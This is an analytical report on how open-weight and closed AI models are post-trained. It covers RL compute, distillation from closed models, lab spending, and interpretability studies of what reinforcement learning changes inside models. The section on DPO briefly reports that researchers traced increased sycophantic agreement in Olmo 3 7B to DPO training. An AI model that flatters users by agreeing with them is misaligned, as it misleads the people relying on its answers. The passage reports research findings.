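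### Which open models lead now, and what their developers disclose

By late 2026, none of the three models from 2025 was among the leaders. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index on 27 October so that 60 per cent of it uses private test sets or held-out answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top model from an open-weight developer, at 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Among downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led at 32.

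Moonshot has since released the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and Mistral has released those of its Large 4 model. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, took the top of the index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Users rank the models slightly differently. On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, the older Kimi K3 ranked 22nd overall in the last full week of November and K3.1 Pro ranked 27th, though the two are within each other's margin of error (table reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). Moonshot therefore seems to lead the open-weight developers, with DeepSeek and Z.ai behind it on the index.

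Moonshot's main account of its recipe is its July report, *Kimi K3* (2026), which emphasises RL across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. The stages are SFT, RL and then MOPD. A summary of *Kimi K3* gives the effort levels as low, high and max. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that three domains at three levels make nine teachers, all built by Moonshot. MOPD merges these teachers into one student, which gets a reward based on the probabilities of the teacher for that domain and effort level. The reward is capped so that it doesn't swing too widely.

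Effort levels are new among these models, and they could matter for interpretability. R1 has one reasoning mode, Qwen3 can switch between two, and K3 learned three amounts of reasoning from three different sets of teachers. Researchers who measure a feature in K3 at one effort level should repeat the measurement at the others before describing it as a property of the model.

Moonshot also argues in the report that open developers have moved quickly on RL and long agent runs but have mostly kept applying them to base models of around a trillion parameters. It predicts that if this continues, their models will converge with one another while the strongest closed models pull away. This is why Moonshot made K3 nearly three times that size. The company has an obvious interest in justifying its largest expense, but Zvi Mowshowitz also guessed that K3 was further behind in pretraining than in post-training.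 Moonshot concedes in the Kimi launch post that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, follows the same pattern, using MOPD to merge more than ten domain experts. Lesser-known developers have also adopted the method. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for Korean-language office work, describes merging twelve domain specialists into one model.

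Not every lab has switched. Z.ai, which had used separate experts for GLM-4.5, trained GLM-5 in sequence, first with SFT and then with RL for reasoning, agent tasks, and general requests, in that order. It used distillation between stages, which helps preserve skills from the earlier ones. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1, announced in June 2026, with three specialist RL runs. It then trained a single model on their outputs in one round of SFT and finished with a long RL run on that model. Lambert considers this closer to R1 than to V4. Timbers thinks the conservative choice was good, because a team that changes too much at once can easily end up with a recipe too complex to work.

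The table lists the post-training stages that each developer describes. NVIDIA has released many of its datasets, but the others have mostly kept their post-training examples and RL tasks private, so the last column lists only gaps other than this one.

| Model | Stages | Source of reward | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Cold-start SFT; reasoning RL; rejection sampling and SFT; general RL | Answer checks and a language check; reward models for general requests | Whether the third stage restarted from the base model; whether the judge in that stage read the chains of thought |
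| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Cold-start SFT; reasoning RL; SFT to fuse thinking modes; general RL | Answer checks, then a mixture of scorers across about 20 tasks | Most details of the reasoning RL; whether preference scoring covered the chain of thought |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | SFT with synthetic agent examples; joint RL | Results in real and synthetic environments; an AI judge; a length penalty | Whether the AI judge saw the reasoning |
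| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | RL on three separate experts; distillation into one model | Separate for each expert | What pressure each expert's rewards put on its chain of thought |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) | SFT; about six domain teachers; MOPD | RL rewards for the teachers; the teachers' token probabilities for the student | The teachers' weights |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | SFT; reasoning RL; agentic RL; general RL, with distillation across stages | Changes with each RL stage | The model's weights after each stage |
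| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | More than ten domain experts; MOPD | RL rewards for the experts; the experts' token probabilities for the student | The experts' weights |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | SFT; more than ten teachers; two rounds of MOPD | As for MiMo-V2-Flash | The teachers' weights and the student's intermediate versions |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | SFT; RL on nine teachers; MOPD | RL rewards for the teachers; a capped reward from the matching teacher for the student | The teachers' weights |

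Developers don't always agree on the details they disclose. Timbers notes that Moonshot, for K2.5, and Z.ai, for GLM-5, both changed the sampling temperature during RL, which controls how varied the model's attempts are. One recommends starting high and going low, and the other recommends the opposite. Timbers also suspects that some changes in recipe follow fashion more than careful testing. NVIDIA, for example, got large gains from an old-fashioned RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super after many developers had moved away from such stages.

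DPO has declined most clearly. Apart from Olmo 3, the leading recipes since R1 have mostly left it out and moved preference training into the RL stages. Lambert thinks developers stopped needing it as they improved the earlier stages. Olmo 3's SFT data was text from other companies' models, largely Qwen and DeepSeek, and was far from what its base model would have written. This left flaws for DPO to fix. A developer that generates its SFT data with its own models has fewer such flaws.

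That weakens one of the more useful results from fully open models, the rise in sycophantic agreement that researchers traced to DPO in Olmo 3 7B. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 don't appear to have a DPO stage, though their RL might produce the same effect. Lambert describes this as a fork in the road. Tülu 3's simple 2024 recipe of SFT, DPO and RL was probably close in outcome to what large companies were doing then, but those three stages no longer represent the frontier for reasoning models, and especially for agents. Researchers now usually have to choose between the training history of a model with a simple recipe and the finished weights of a model with a current one.

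### What can be compared with the closed models

The clearest descriptions closed developers have given of the order of their post-training stages are old. OpenAI published InstructGPT's recipe in 2022, and Google described the same sequence for the first Gemini models in 2023. Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper also describes an order, in which RL follows self-revision. None of these describes how the companies train their current assistants.

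They have been vaguer about reasoning models. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used large-scale RL to teach the model to reason with a chain of thought, but it didn't list the stages before or after. It gave more detail about one part of safety training, which uses SFT on reasoning that refers to written safety rules, then RL with a judge that has access to those rules. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, list ingredients such as human feedback and the constitution but don't give a sequence that could go in the table above.

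Three kinds of training are used for both open models and frontier assistants: SFT on example responses, large-scale RL that produces long chains of thought, and RL with a learned scorer or an AI judge for requests that no program can check. Researchers can reasonably study R1 and R1-Zero to learn whether long-chain RL can produce a feature at all. The answer is relevant to o1's successors because they went through the same kind of training.

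Outsiders can't compare the order of training stages in open and closed models. The order matters, and open developers disagree about whether to apply preference training before reasoning RL, after it, or in alternating rounds. Nor can outsiders tell whether Claude, GPT or Gemini went through RL directly or learned from specialist models. For GPT, the best available evidence is Lambert's unsourced remark about specialists. Closed developers don't necessarily follow the best open recipes. Microsoft, which has plenty of money, published a recipe in June 2026 that resembles R1's more than V4's, and another company could have chosen either approach.

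This limits some interpretability claims more than others. Suppose a team finds a feature in Kimi K3 that becomes active when the model detects an error in its own work. The team could reasonably suggest that long-chain RL tends to produce such features, and look for similar ones in R1, which had its own RL. If R1 has the feature too, the suggestion no longer depends on how Moonshot merged its teachers, and it is more likely to hold for a closed model whose recipe is unknown. But if the team finds that a particular stage created the feature, or that a later stage suppressed it, Claude's published training has no stage to compare it with.

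## How much reinforcement learning each side does, and what copying from closed models makes up for

Two developers can both report "SFT, then RL" when one ran the RL for a couple of hours and the other ran it for a month on thousands of chips. The usual unit for the amount of RL is the GPU-hour, or one AI chip working for one hour. A few open-weight developers have published GPU-hours for their RL. For Claude, GPT and Gemini there are only outsiders' estimates, which mostly cover total spending.

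### What open-weight developers have disclosed

DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips and published the cost in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero, the experiment without SFT, ran for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 itself took about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and generating examples for SFT took another 5,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000. The total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

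Pretraining took far more compute. The developer and blogger Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, gives 2,788,000 H800 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, whose base model was R1's starting point. The total DeepSeek counted for R1 and R1-Zero is about 5 per cent of that.

Even this small figure overstates the RL applied to R1's own weights, because more than two-thirds of it went into R1-Zero, a separate model. If DeepSeek restarted from the base model for its second round of SFT, as its list of settings also indicates, the RL applied directly to the released weights took only part of the 41,000 GPU-hours.

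Beam, a model from the American startup Reflection AI, had a much bigger RL run. It has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* reports that Reflection spent four weeks on RL with about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks from nearly a million environments. Reflection started roughly 1.3 billion sandboxes, isolated computers where a model can run code and a program can check the result. The company says scores were still climbing when the run ended.

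The most GPU-hours the run could have used is

10,500 chips × 28 days × 24 hours = 7,056,000

or about 7.1 million. The true number is probably lower, since this assumes that every chip worked on RL for every hour of the four weeks, and runs of this size lose time to failures and restarts. Still, 7.1 million is 48 times R1's total and about two and a half times what DeepSeek spent on V3. A GB300 is also a newer and much faster chip than an H800, so the difference in arithmetic is probably larger than the difference in hours.

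Beam also made about 25 times as many attempts as R1-Zero, if R1-Zero used the RL settings in DeepSeek's paper throughout. Those settings have 32 questions per update and 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts per update. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, from the research institute Epoch AI, counted about 8,000 updates from the charts in DeepSeek's paper. On that assumption, R1-Zero made about 4 million attempts, each taking about a minute and a half of one chip's time. Beam's attempts took up to four minutes each on a faster chip. Reflection was training an agent, and an agent's attempt at a task can include many rounds of running code and reading the output.

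This didn't put Beam ahead of other open models. On Terminal Bench v2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 80.1, against 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Moonshot and DeepSeek don't appear to have published RL compute for those models, so outsiders can't tell whether they did more RL than Reflection or got better results with less.

The released Beam is also a merged model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained an agentic expert and an alignment expert separately, then used on-policy distillation to combine them in one student. A researcher studying Beam therefore sees the effects of the big RL run only as distillation carried them into the student.

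*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a reasoning model for Indian languages whose released RL run took 763 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with about 17,205 for SFT. Beam's RL run may have been 9,000 times as large, so describing a model as "trained with RL" gives little idea of how much RL it received.

Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi describe their RL stages in some detail but don't appear to give GPU-hours for them. In January, the analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Alibaba's Qwen team was using around 5 per cent as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, about the same share as for R1. They also wrote that most Chinese labs were still early in scaling RL. The estimate predates Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, whose developers may well have spent more.

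### Why GPU-hours and FLOP give different answers

GPU-hours measure how long a chip was in use, while FLOP (floating-point operations) count the arithmetic it did. The two are linked by utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, which is low in RL. In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens of existing text at once. Most of the work in RL is writing new attempts, which a model does one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token, so its arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting.

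Denain and Wu (2026), in the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilization for pretraining and SFT. For RL they give 5 to 20 per cent in the body of the article but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, and they don't reconcile the two. Both RL ranges are lower than the range for pretraining and SFT.

R1 makes a convenient example because the chip is known. Denain and Wu put an H800's peak speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, the 142,000 GPU-hours of the R1-Zero and R1 runs would come to

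142,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

At 5 to 20 per cent utilization, the chips did between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So RL took 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as pretraining but did about 1 to 3 per cent as much arithmetic. With the appendix's lowest value, that share would be about 0.2 per cent.

The claim that a developer spent "a third of its compute on RL" is therefore ambiguous without the unit. Neither unit measures how much RL changed the model, because most of the chip time goes into generating attempts, and the weights change only in the update that follows.

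Outside estimates of RL compute can be badly wrong even when the developer has published a paper. Shortly after R1 came out, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's RL took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported $202,000 and 101,000 GPU-hours, and the chips couldn't have done as much arithmetic as Epoch AI estimated in that time, even at full speed. Epoch AI had assumed 1,024 questions per update with 64 attempts at each, or 65,536 attempts, based on the settings of an earlier DeepSeek model. It had flagged this as its biggest uncertainty, and DeepSeek later listed only 512 attempts per update. Outsiders estimating the RL behind Claude have no such paper to start from.

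### What is known about the closed side

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published the RL compute of any current assistant, whether in GPU-hours, in FLOP or as a share of training. Epoch AI estimates total training compute without separating RL from pretraining, and it has no estimate for most closed models of 2026. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5, from August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 11 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) and 16 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10²⁴).

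The gap in spending is similar. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that publish most of their models. The comparison leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models interpretability researchers most often choose.

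Most of this money doesn't go into final training runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training that produce released models. Denain and Wu compared the cost of those runs at MiniMax and Z.ai with each company's research spending. Their data was unusually good because both companies disclosed that spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
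|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (second half of 2024 to first half of 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Multiplying the columns gives about $480 million for OpenAI's final runs, $32 million for MiniMax's and $27 million for Z.ai's. OpenAI outspent MiniMax 35 to 1 on research compute but only 15 to 1 on final runs. That would fit the idea that a follower can skip some experiments because it can see what worked for the leader. Denain and Wu are cautious about this because Z.ai spent a similar share on final runs to OpenAI, about 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run compute probably went into a single video model, and the comparison covers only three companies.

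Reflection's finances suggest the same pattern. FutureSearch's *Reflection AI forecast* estimates that the startup spends roughly $150 million a month on rented compute. Even at a guessed GB300 price of $5 per GPU-hour, Beam's RL run would have cost at most about $35 million, less than a quarter of that monthly bill.

The best evidence on RL from a closed developer concerns OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel say it used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more RL compute. If they are right, RL contributed a great deal to the GPT models of that period. They think Google did much less, and that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch probably took under 5 per cent as much compute as pretraining. The share for Gemini 3 was higher, they say, but still small compared with other labs. Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have had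 no more post-training than Qwen, relative to pretraining. Lambert cites an outside estimate that post-training and RL take more than half of the compute at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this is hard to compare with the Google shares because it may include all the experiments.

Closed frontier assistants differ in how much RL they have had, so a researcher who asks whether an open model has had as much should say which assistant they mean. On these estimates, R1 would be a much closer match for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for o3.

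RL also needs tasks, and closed companies buy them in bulk. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites for training agents, often for about $20,000 each, and Anthropic works with more than a dozen companies that build environments. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2. The difference may be partly due to budget, since Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, a big supplier of training data to the American labs, also sells to Moonshot and Z.ai. The algorithms may differ as well. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, expected closed labs to keep using their own versions of PPO, which already differed greatly from the public version, while open developers mostly adopted GRPO.

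### Copying from closed models

An open developer that can't afford as much RL can train on text that a closed model wrote. The closed model's RL has already shaped that text, so the developer gets some of the benefit of that RL for the price of the queries. Closed companies object to this, and their terms generally forbid it.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying from Claude. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges, more than either of the other two. Epoch AI thinks this could amount to 100 billion tokens. The SFT set DeepSeek used for R1 and its smaller distilled models had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. If the 100 billion estimate is right, MiniMax had over 20 times as much text from Claude as DeepSeek used to turn Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models.

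DeepSeek has said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The statement accompanied the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in 2025. Because it predates Anthropic's accusation and covers only R1, it can't establish what DeepSeek or anyone else did later.

Outsiders have trouble checking claims of copying because AI-written text is now common on the web, and base models learn from some of it even when no one intends to copy. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu cite this as very weak evidence of distillation, since ordinary web text could have the same effect.

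Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. Days before its release, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier. Then Moonshot, with about 300 employees, released a model that early testers put level with Claude Opus 4.8, though still short of the top closed models. In reactions collected by The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, credited a small, talented team with strong research in RL, architecture and data. He also noted that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, so Moonshot may have had more compute than people assumed.

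Mowshowitz thought distillation from Claude explained part of K3's performance, and guessed that most of the distillation came from Fable. But he was less impressed with K3 and thought there wasn't much left to explain. After he allowed for its flattering benchmark scores, it looked like what he would expect from a Kimi model of that size, and its preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models.

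None of them thinks that distillation explains everything. They disagree about how good K3 is, and so about how much there is to explain. Bakker started from the results and thought they were too good for copying to explain. Mowshowitz first discounted the results, then thought the model's size could explain most of what remained. Neither has seen Moonshot's training data. Moonshot could settle much of this by listing where its SFT examples came from, and Anthropic could help by publishing what it knows about the accounts it believes Moonshot used.

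### Whether copying carries over the post-training or only its surface

Imitation can transfer skills, as shown by the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, since DeepSeek used no RL on them. Epoch AI reports their results on AIME (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH (easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
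|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored within ten points of its teacher, R1, on every benchmark. The smallest model kept most of R1's MATH score but scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME and GPQA, so MATH alone makes it look much closer to R1 than it is. GPQA requires a lot of knowledge, and a small model can store less of it.

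An outside copier is also in a weaker position than DeepSeek, which had R1's full chains of thought. OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning secret, so a copier gets polished answers without the reasoning. Epoch AI's article on R1 suggests OpenAI does this because fine-tuning a base model on a limited amount of reasoning text is enough to make it a competent reasoner. A copier also can't get the full token probabilities that Xiaomi and NVIDIA used to merge their own specialist models. Even with those probabilities, NVIDIA's student model fell short of its teachers.

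What a copier learns also depends on what it asks. Suppose a developer sends Claude five million coding tasks and trains a model on the answers. The model will probably pick up Claude's habits of planning a change, running the tests and explaining the result. It would learn little directly about how Claude handles questions about medicine, grief or explosives, because the developer didn't ask any, though it might pick up some of Claude's general manner. The copier sees the results of Anthropic's RL, but not the reward or the attempts that scored badly.

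For these reasons, copying seems more likely to supplement RL than to replace it. Epoch AI cites Lambert's point that a model usually needs large-scale RL, in which it learns from its own trial and error, to reason well across many environments. Copied examples can reduce the compute this RL takes, though, because a weak starting model wastes much of its early RL on problems where every attempt fails, whereas one that has already imitated a strong reasoner succeeds some of the time from the start. If this is right, distillation substitutes best for the early part of an RL run, and the developer still has to do the rest.

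Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Evidence for the size of the saving is limited. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributes.

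Interpretability researchers will find it hard to tell a copied skill from one learned through RL. If K3 checks its own work the way Claude does, it may have learned to do so from Moonshot's RL or by imitating transcripts in which Claude does it. The behaviour would be much the same either way, and the weights alone wouldn't identify the source.

### Why a short lag in capability doesn't show equal RL

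Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured the lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that closed companies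 may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

His older figures are the most useful here. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, when hardly anyone outside the closed companies was doing heavy RL with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL, was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. If the lag tracked how closely open developers matched the closed ones on RL, it should have shrunk as RL spread among them. Instead, it rose and fell within a range of a few months.

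One reason is that developers can raise a benchmark score in several ways. K3's unusual size or any training on Claude's text could offset a shortage of RL.

RL's returns may also shrink as a run grows. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes RL that gives "long, log-linear performance improvement", which presumably means that each doubling of training adds about the same amount to the score. Beam's run was up to 48 times the size of R1's, or between five and six doublings. If each doubling added two points on some benchmark, a 48-fold difference in RL would add about 11 points, which a better base model could offset completely.

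Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 could therefore have the same score on Raschka's index after very different amounts of RL. Moonshot might have used a tenth of Anthropic's RL compute on a stronger base model, or about as much on a weaker one. If a longer run does more than improve skills the base model already has, researchers studying the weights would need to know which of these happened.

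## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

A model with less RL is a fair stand-in for one with more if RL mostly strengthens features already in the base model, but not if RL keeps building new mechanisms. Researchers can test this on copies of a single base model, which avoids comparing models with different base models, such as an open model and Claude.

### Whether RL produces answers that the base model couldn't

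Researchers first looked at outputs. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, because a model that fails a problem on its first attempt may solve it on its fortieth. In their survey, Hu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which RL improved pass@1 but the base model caught up at large k. Yue's team concluded that RL uncovers abilities the base model already has.

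Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, picked 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right after it. They then gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem. It solved all 29 at least once, and about 24 per cent of its attempts succeeded.

One reason to expect this is that, under GRPO's formula, a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on the model. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries and gets 16 attempts per round. The chance of at least one success in a round is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is about 0.16 per cent. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) links RL's success to whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

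The same arithmetic suggests that long runs may differ from short ones. Over thousands of updates, a model has many chances to produce a rare success, and each success changes the model before its next attempt. Training could therefore reach, in small steps, a solution that the base model would almost never have written. Hu and colleagues describe a similar theoretical analysis, in which RL first reinforces tokens the model already chose often, and reinforces rarer, better ones only when the common ones offer no further gain. If that is right, experiments with short runs will tend to find that RL adds nothing new.

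Some experiments do find that models produce new solutions after RL. Hu and colleagues reconcile these findings with Yue's result by citing tests on synthetic reasoning tasks. In those tests, RL extended a model's abilities if SFT had first taught it the basic skills separately, but not if SFT had taught it whole reasoning traces. DeepSeek and Alibaba both used whole traces for their cold starts, though results on synthetic tasks may not carry over to models of that size.

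In *KARL* (2026), Databricks argues that RL did more than sharpen what its model already preferred, and the results support this. Databricks used RL to train GLM-4.5 Air, an open model from Z.ai, to answer questions by searching large collections of documents. The training used two kinds of task: finding the one entity that meets several conditions, and writing reports from biomedical abstracts. The model also improved at four kinds of search task outside its training, such as calculating from tables in long financial reports. It learned to summarise its own history when that history grew too long, though Databricks gave it no examples of good summaries and rewarded only the outcome of the task.

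*KARL*'s evidence is behavioural, and the improvement on new tasks could come from a general habit the model already had, such as searching more persistently. Databricks started from GLM-4.5 Air, which Z.ai had already post-trained with RL. The final model reflects more RL than Databricks added, so *KARL* can't show what RL does to a base model.

The effects of RL seem to depend heavily on what the base model saw in pretraining. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), researchers pretrained small models on mixtures of maths data, including TinyGSM, whose solutions are written as Python code. RL then pushed the models toward a single style of solution from the mixture. In one run, a model that had mostly answered in ordinary language switched to the TinyGSM style partway through, and its scores collapsed briefly before recovering. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that the largest share of RL's gains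 in its maths experiments came from choosing among strategies learned in pretraining, and that no new reasoning patterns emerged.

### How features differ after RL and after imitation

The most careful comparison of features comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems, one using GRPO with a reward for correct final answers and the other using SFT on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. They later repeated this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the same pattern.

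They then trained crosscoders on each model's middle layer and compared the lengths of each feature's directions in the original and trained models:

score = length in trained model / (length in original model + length in trained model)

A feature scores 0.5 if both versions use it equally, 0.8 if its direction is four times as long in the trained model, and 1 if it exists only in the trained model. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced many features above 0.8, and some near 0 that the model had apparently dropped. RL produced very few at either extreme.

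The distinctive features also stabilized later in RL than in SFT. The team saved each model five times during training and listed the 50 features most specific to it each time. The lists overlapped heavily from one checkpoint to the next during SFT, but during RL they had almost nothing in common until near the end of the run. So a researcher who stops an RL run early may record distinctive features that more training would replace.

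RL and SFT also had different effects outside maths, as these scores (in per cent) show:

| Model | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

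Qwen3-4B-Base scored no better on CommonsenseQA than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. RL raised its score to 50.5% but did not improve Qwen2.5-7B, which already did well on the test. RL on maths problems probably taught the smaller model to give its answers properly, without teaching either model much common sense.

Shi and colleagues looked for features that caused the wider improvement. They took questions that the RL model got right and the original got wrong, and kept the features that were much more active in the RL model on every benchmark. This left 50 features in the Qwen3 model and 16 in the Qwen2.5 model. Switching these features off made the RL models get between 14 and 46 per cent of the questions wrong. Turning them up in the original models made those models get between 12 and 56 per cent right. The researchers concluded that the original models already had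 the necessary knowledge but weren't using it.

The selection of questions makes these numbers look stronger than they are. The test used only questions that the RL model got right and the original model got wrong, so any disturbance could only hurt the RL model and only help the original. On questions with four options, the original would get about 25 per cent right if it simply started guessing. Shi and colleagues don't report the same test with randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the effect to discount.

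There are also two reasons to be cautious about the contrast between RL and SFT. Crosscoders can miss features that training added, but they can also label a feature as new when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces this second mistake to the sparsity penalty used to train crosscoders. Some of the features that SFT seemed to add may therefore already have been in the original model. The comparison of RL and SFT also used a learning rate (the size of each update) 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, which could explain part of the contrast.

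*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces the tool use a model learned through RL to one feature, which looks like the kind of new mechanism that Shi and colleagues rarely found. It uses a different kind of crosscoder from theirs, with part of the dictionary reserved for each of the models it compares. The reserved section will end up containing something regardless, so finding a feature there is weak evidence that RL created it. The two kinds of crosscoder can go wrong in different ways, so a good test would run both on the same pair of models.

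### What a model learns first

Du and colleagues used a single SAE to follow features through training, because feature numbers are arbitrary and don't match between separately trained SAEs. They trained it on pooled activations from the original model and its RL checkpoints, then applied it unchanged to each checkpoint. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained for 600 updates.

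RL substantially changed about ten features. Most of those that grew respond to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical formulas, while those that shrank respond to things like the people and units in a problem. About 86 per cent of the total growth happened in the first 50 updates. The changes were nearly five times as large near the output as in the early layers.

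The team's reward required a correct answer inside a special wrapper, so they scored the model both with and without that requirement. During the run, accuracy rose from 5 to 17.5 per cent with the wrapper required, but only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent without it. The model had mostly learned to present answers in a form that the grading program could find. Adding the directions of the strengthened features to the original model had much the same effect as RL. According to the abstract, this recovered around 80 per cent of RL's gain, but in the detailed results it matched RL or did slightly better, with wide error margins.

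This fits the finding in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) that many supposed reasoning features track verbal cues that often come with reasoning. A feature may respond to a word such as "wait", and adding the feature may make the model write "wait" more often, even if the feature plays no part in solving the problem.

Longer training did improve the reasoning. Du and colleagues resumed training from the point where progress had seemed to stop and continued for 2,000 updates. Accuracy without the wrapper requirement rose from 30 to 40.8 per cent. They also identified a set of features needed for arithmetic. Removing these features cut accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But boosting the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 6 of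 the roughly 34 points gained through RL. The features stayed active throughout the RL model's answers, while in the original model they faded.

The original model and the RL model both have the arithmetic features, so comparing their dictionaries would show no difference. The models differ in how long those features stay active, and a researcher using one model to stand in for the other would see this only by following the model through a whole answer.

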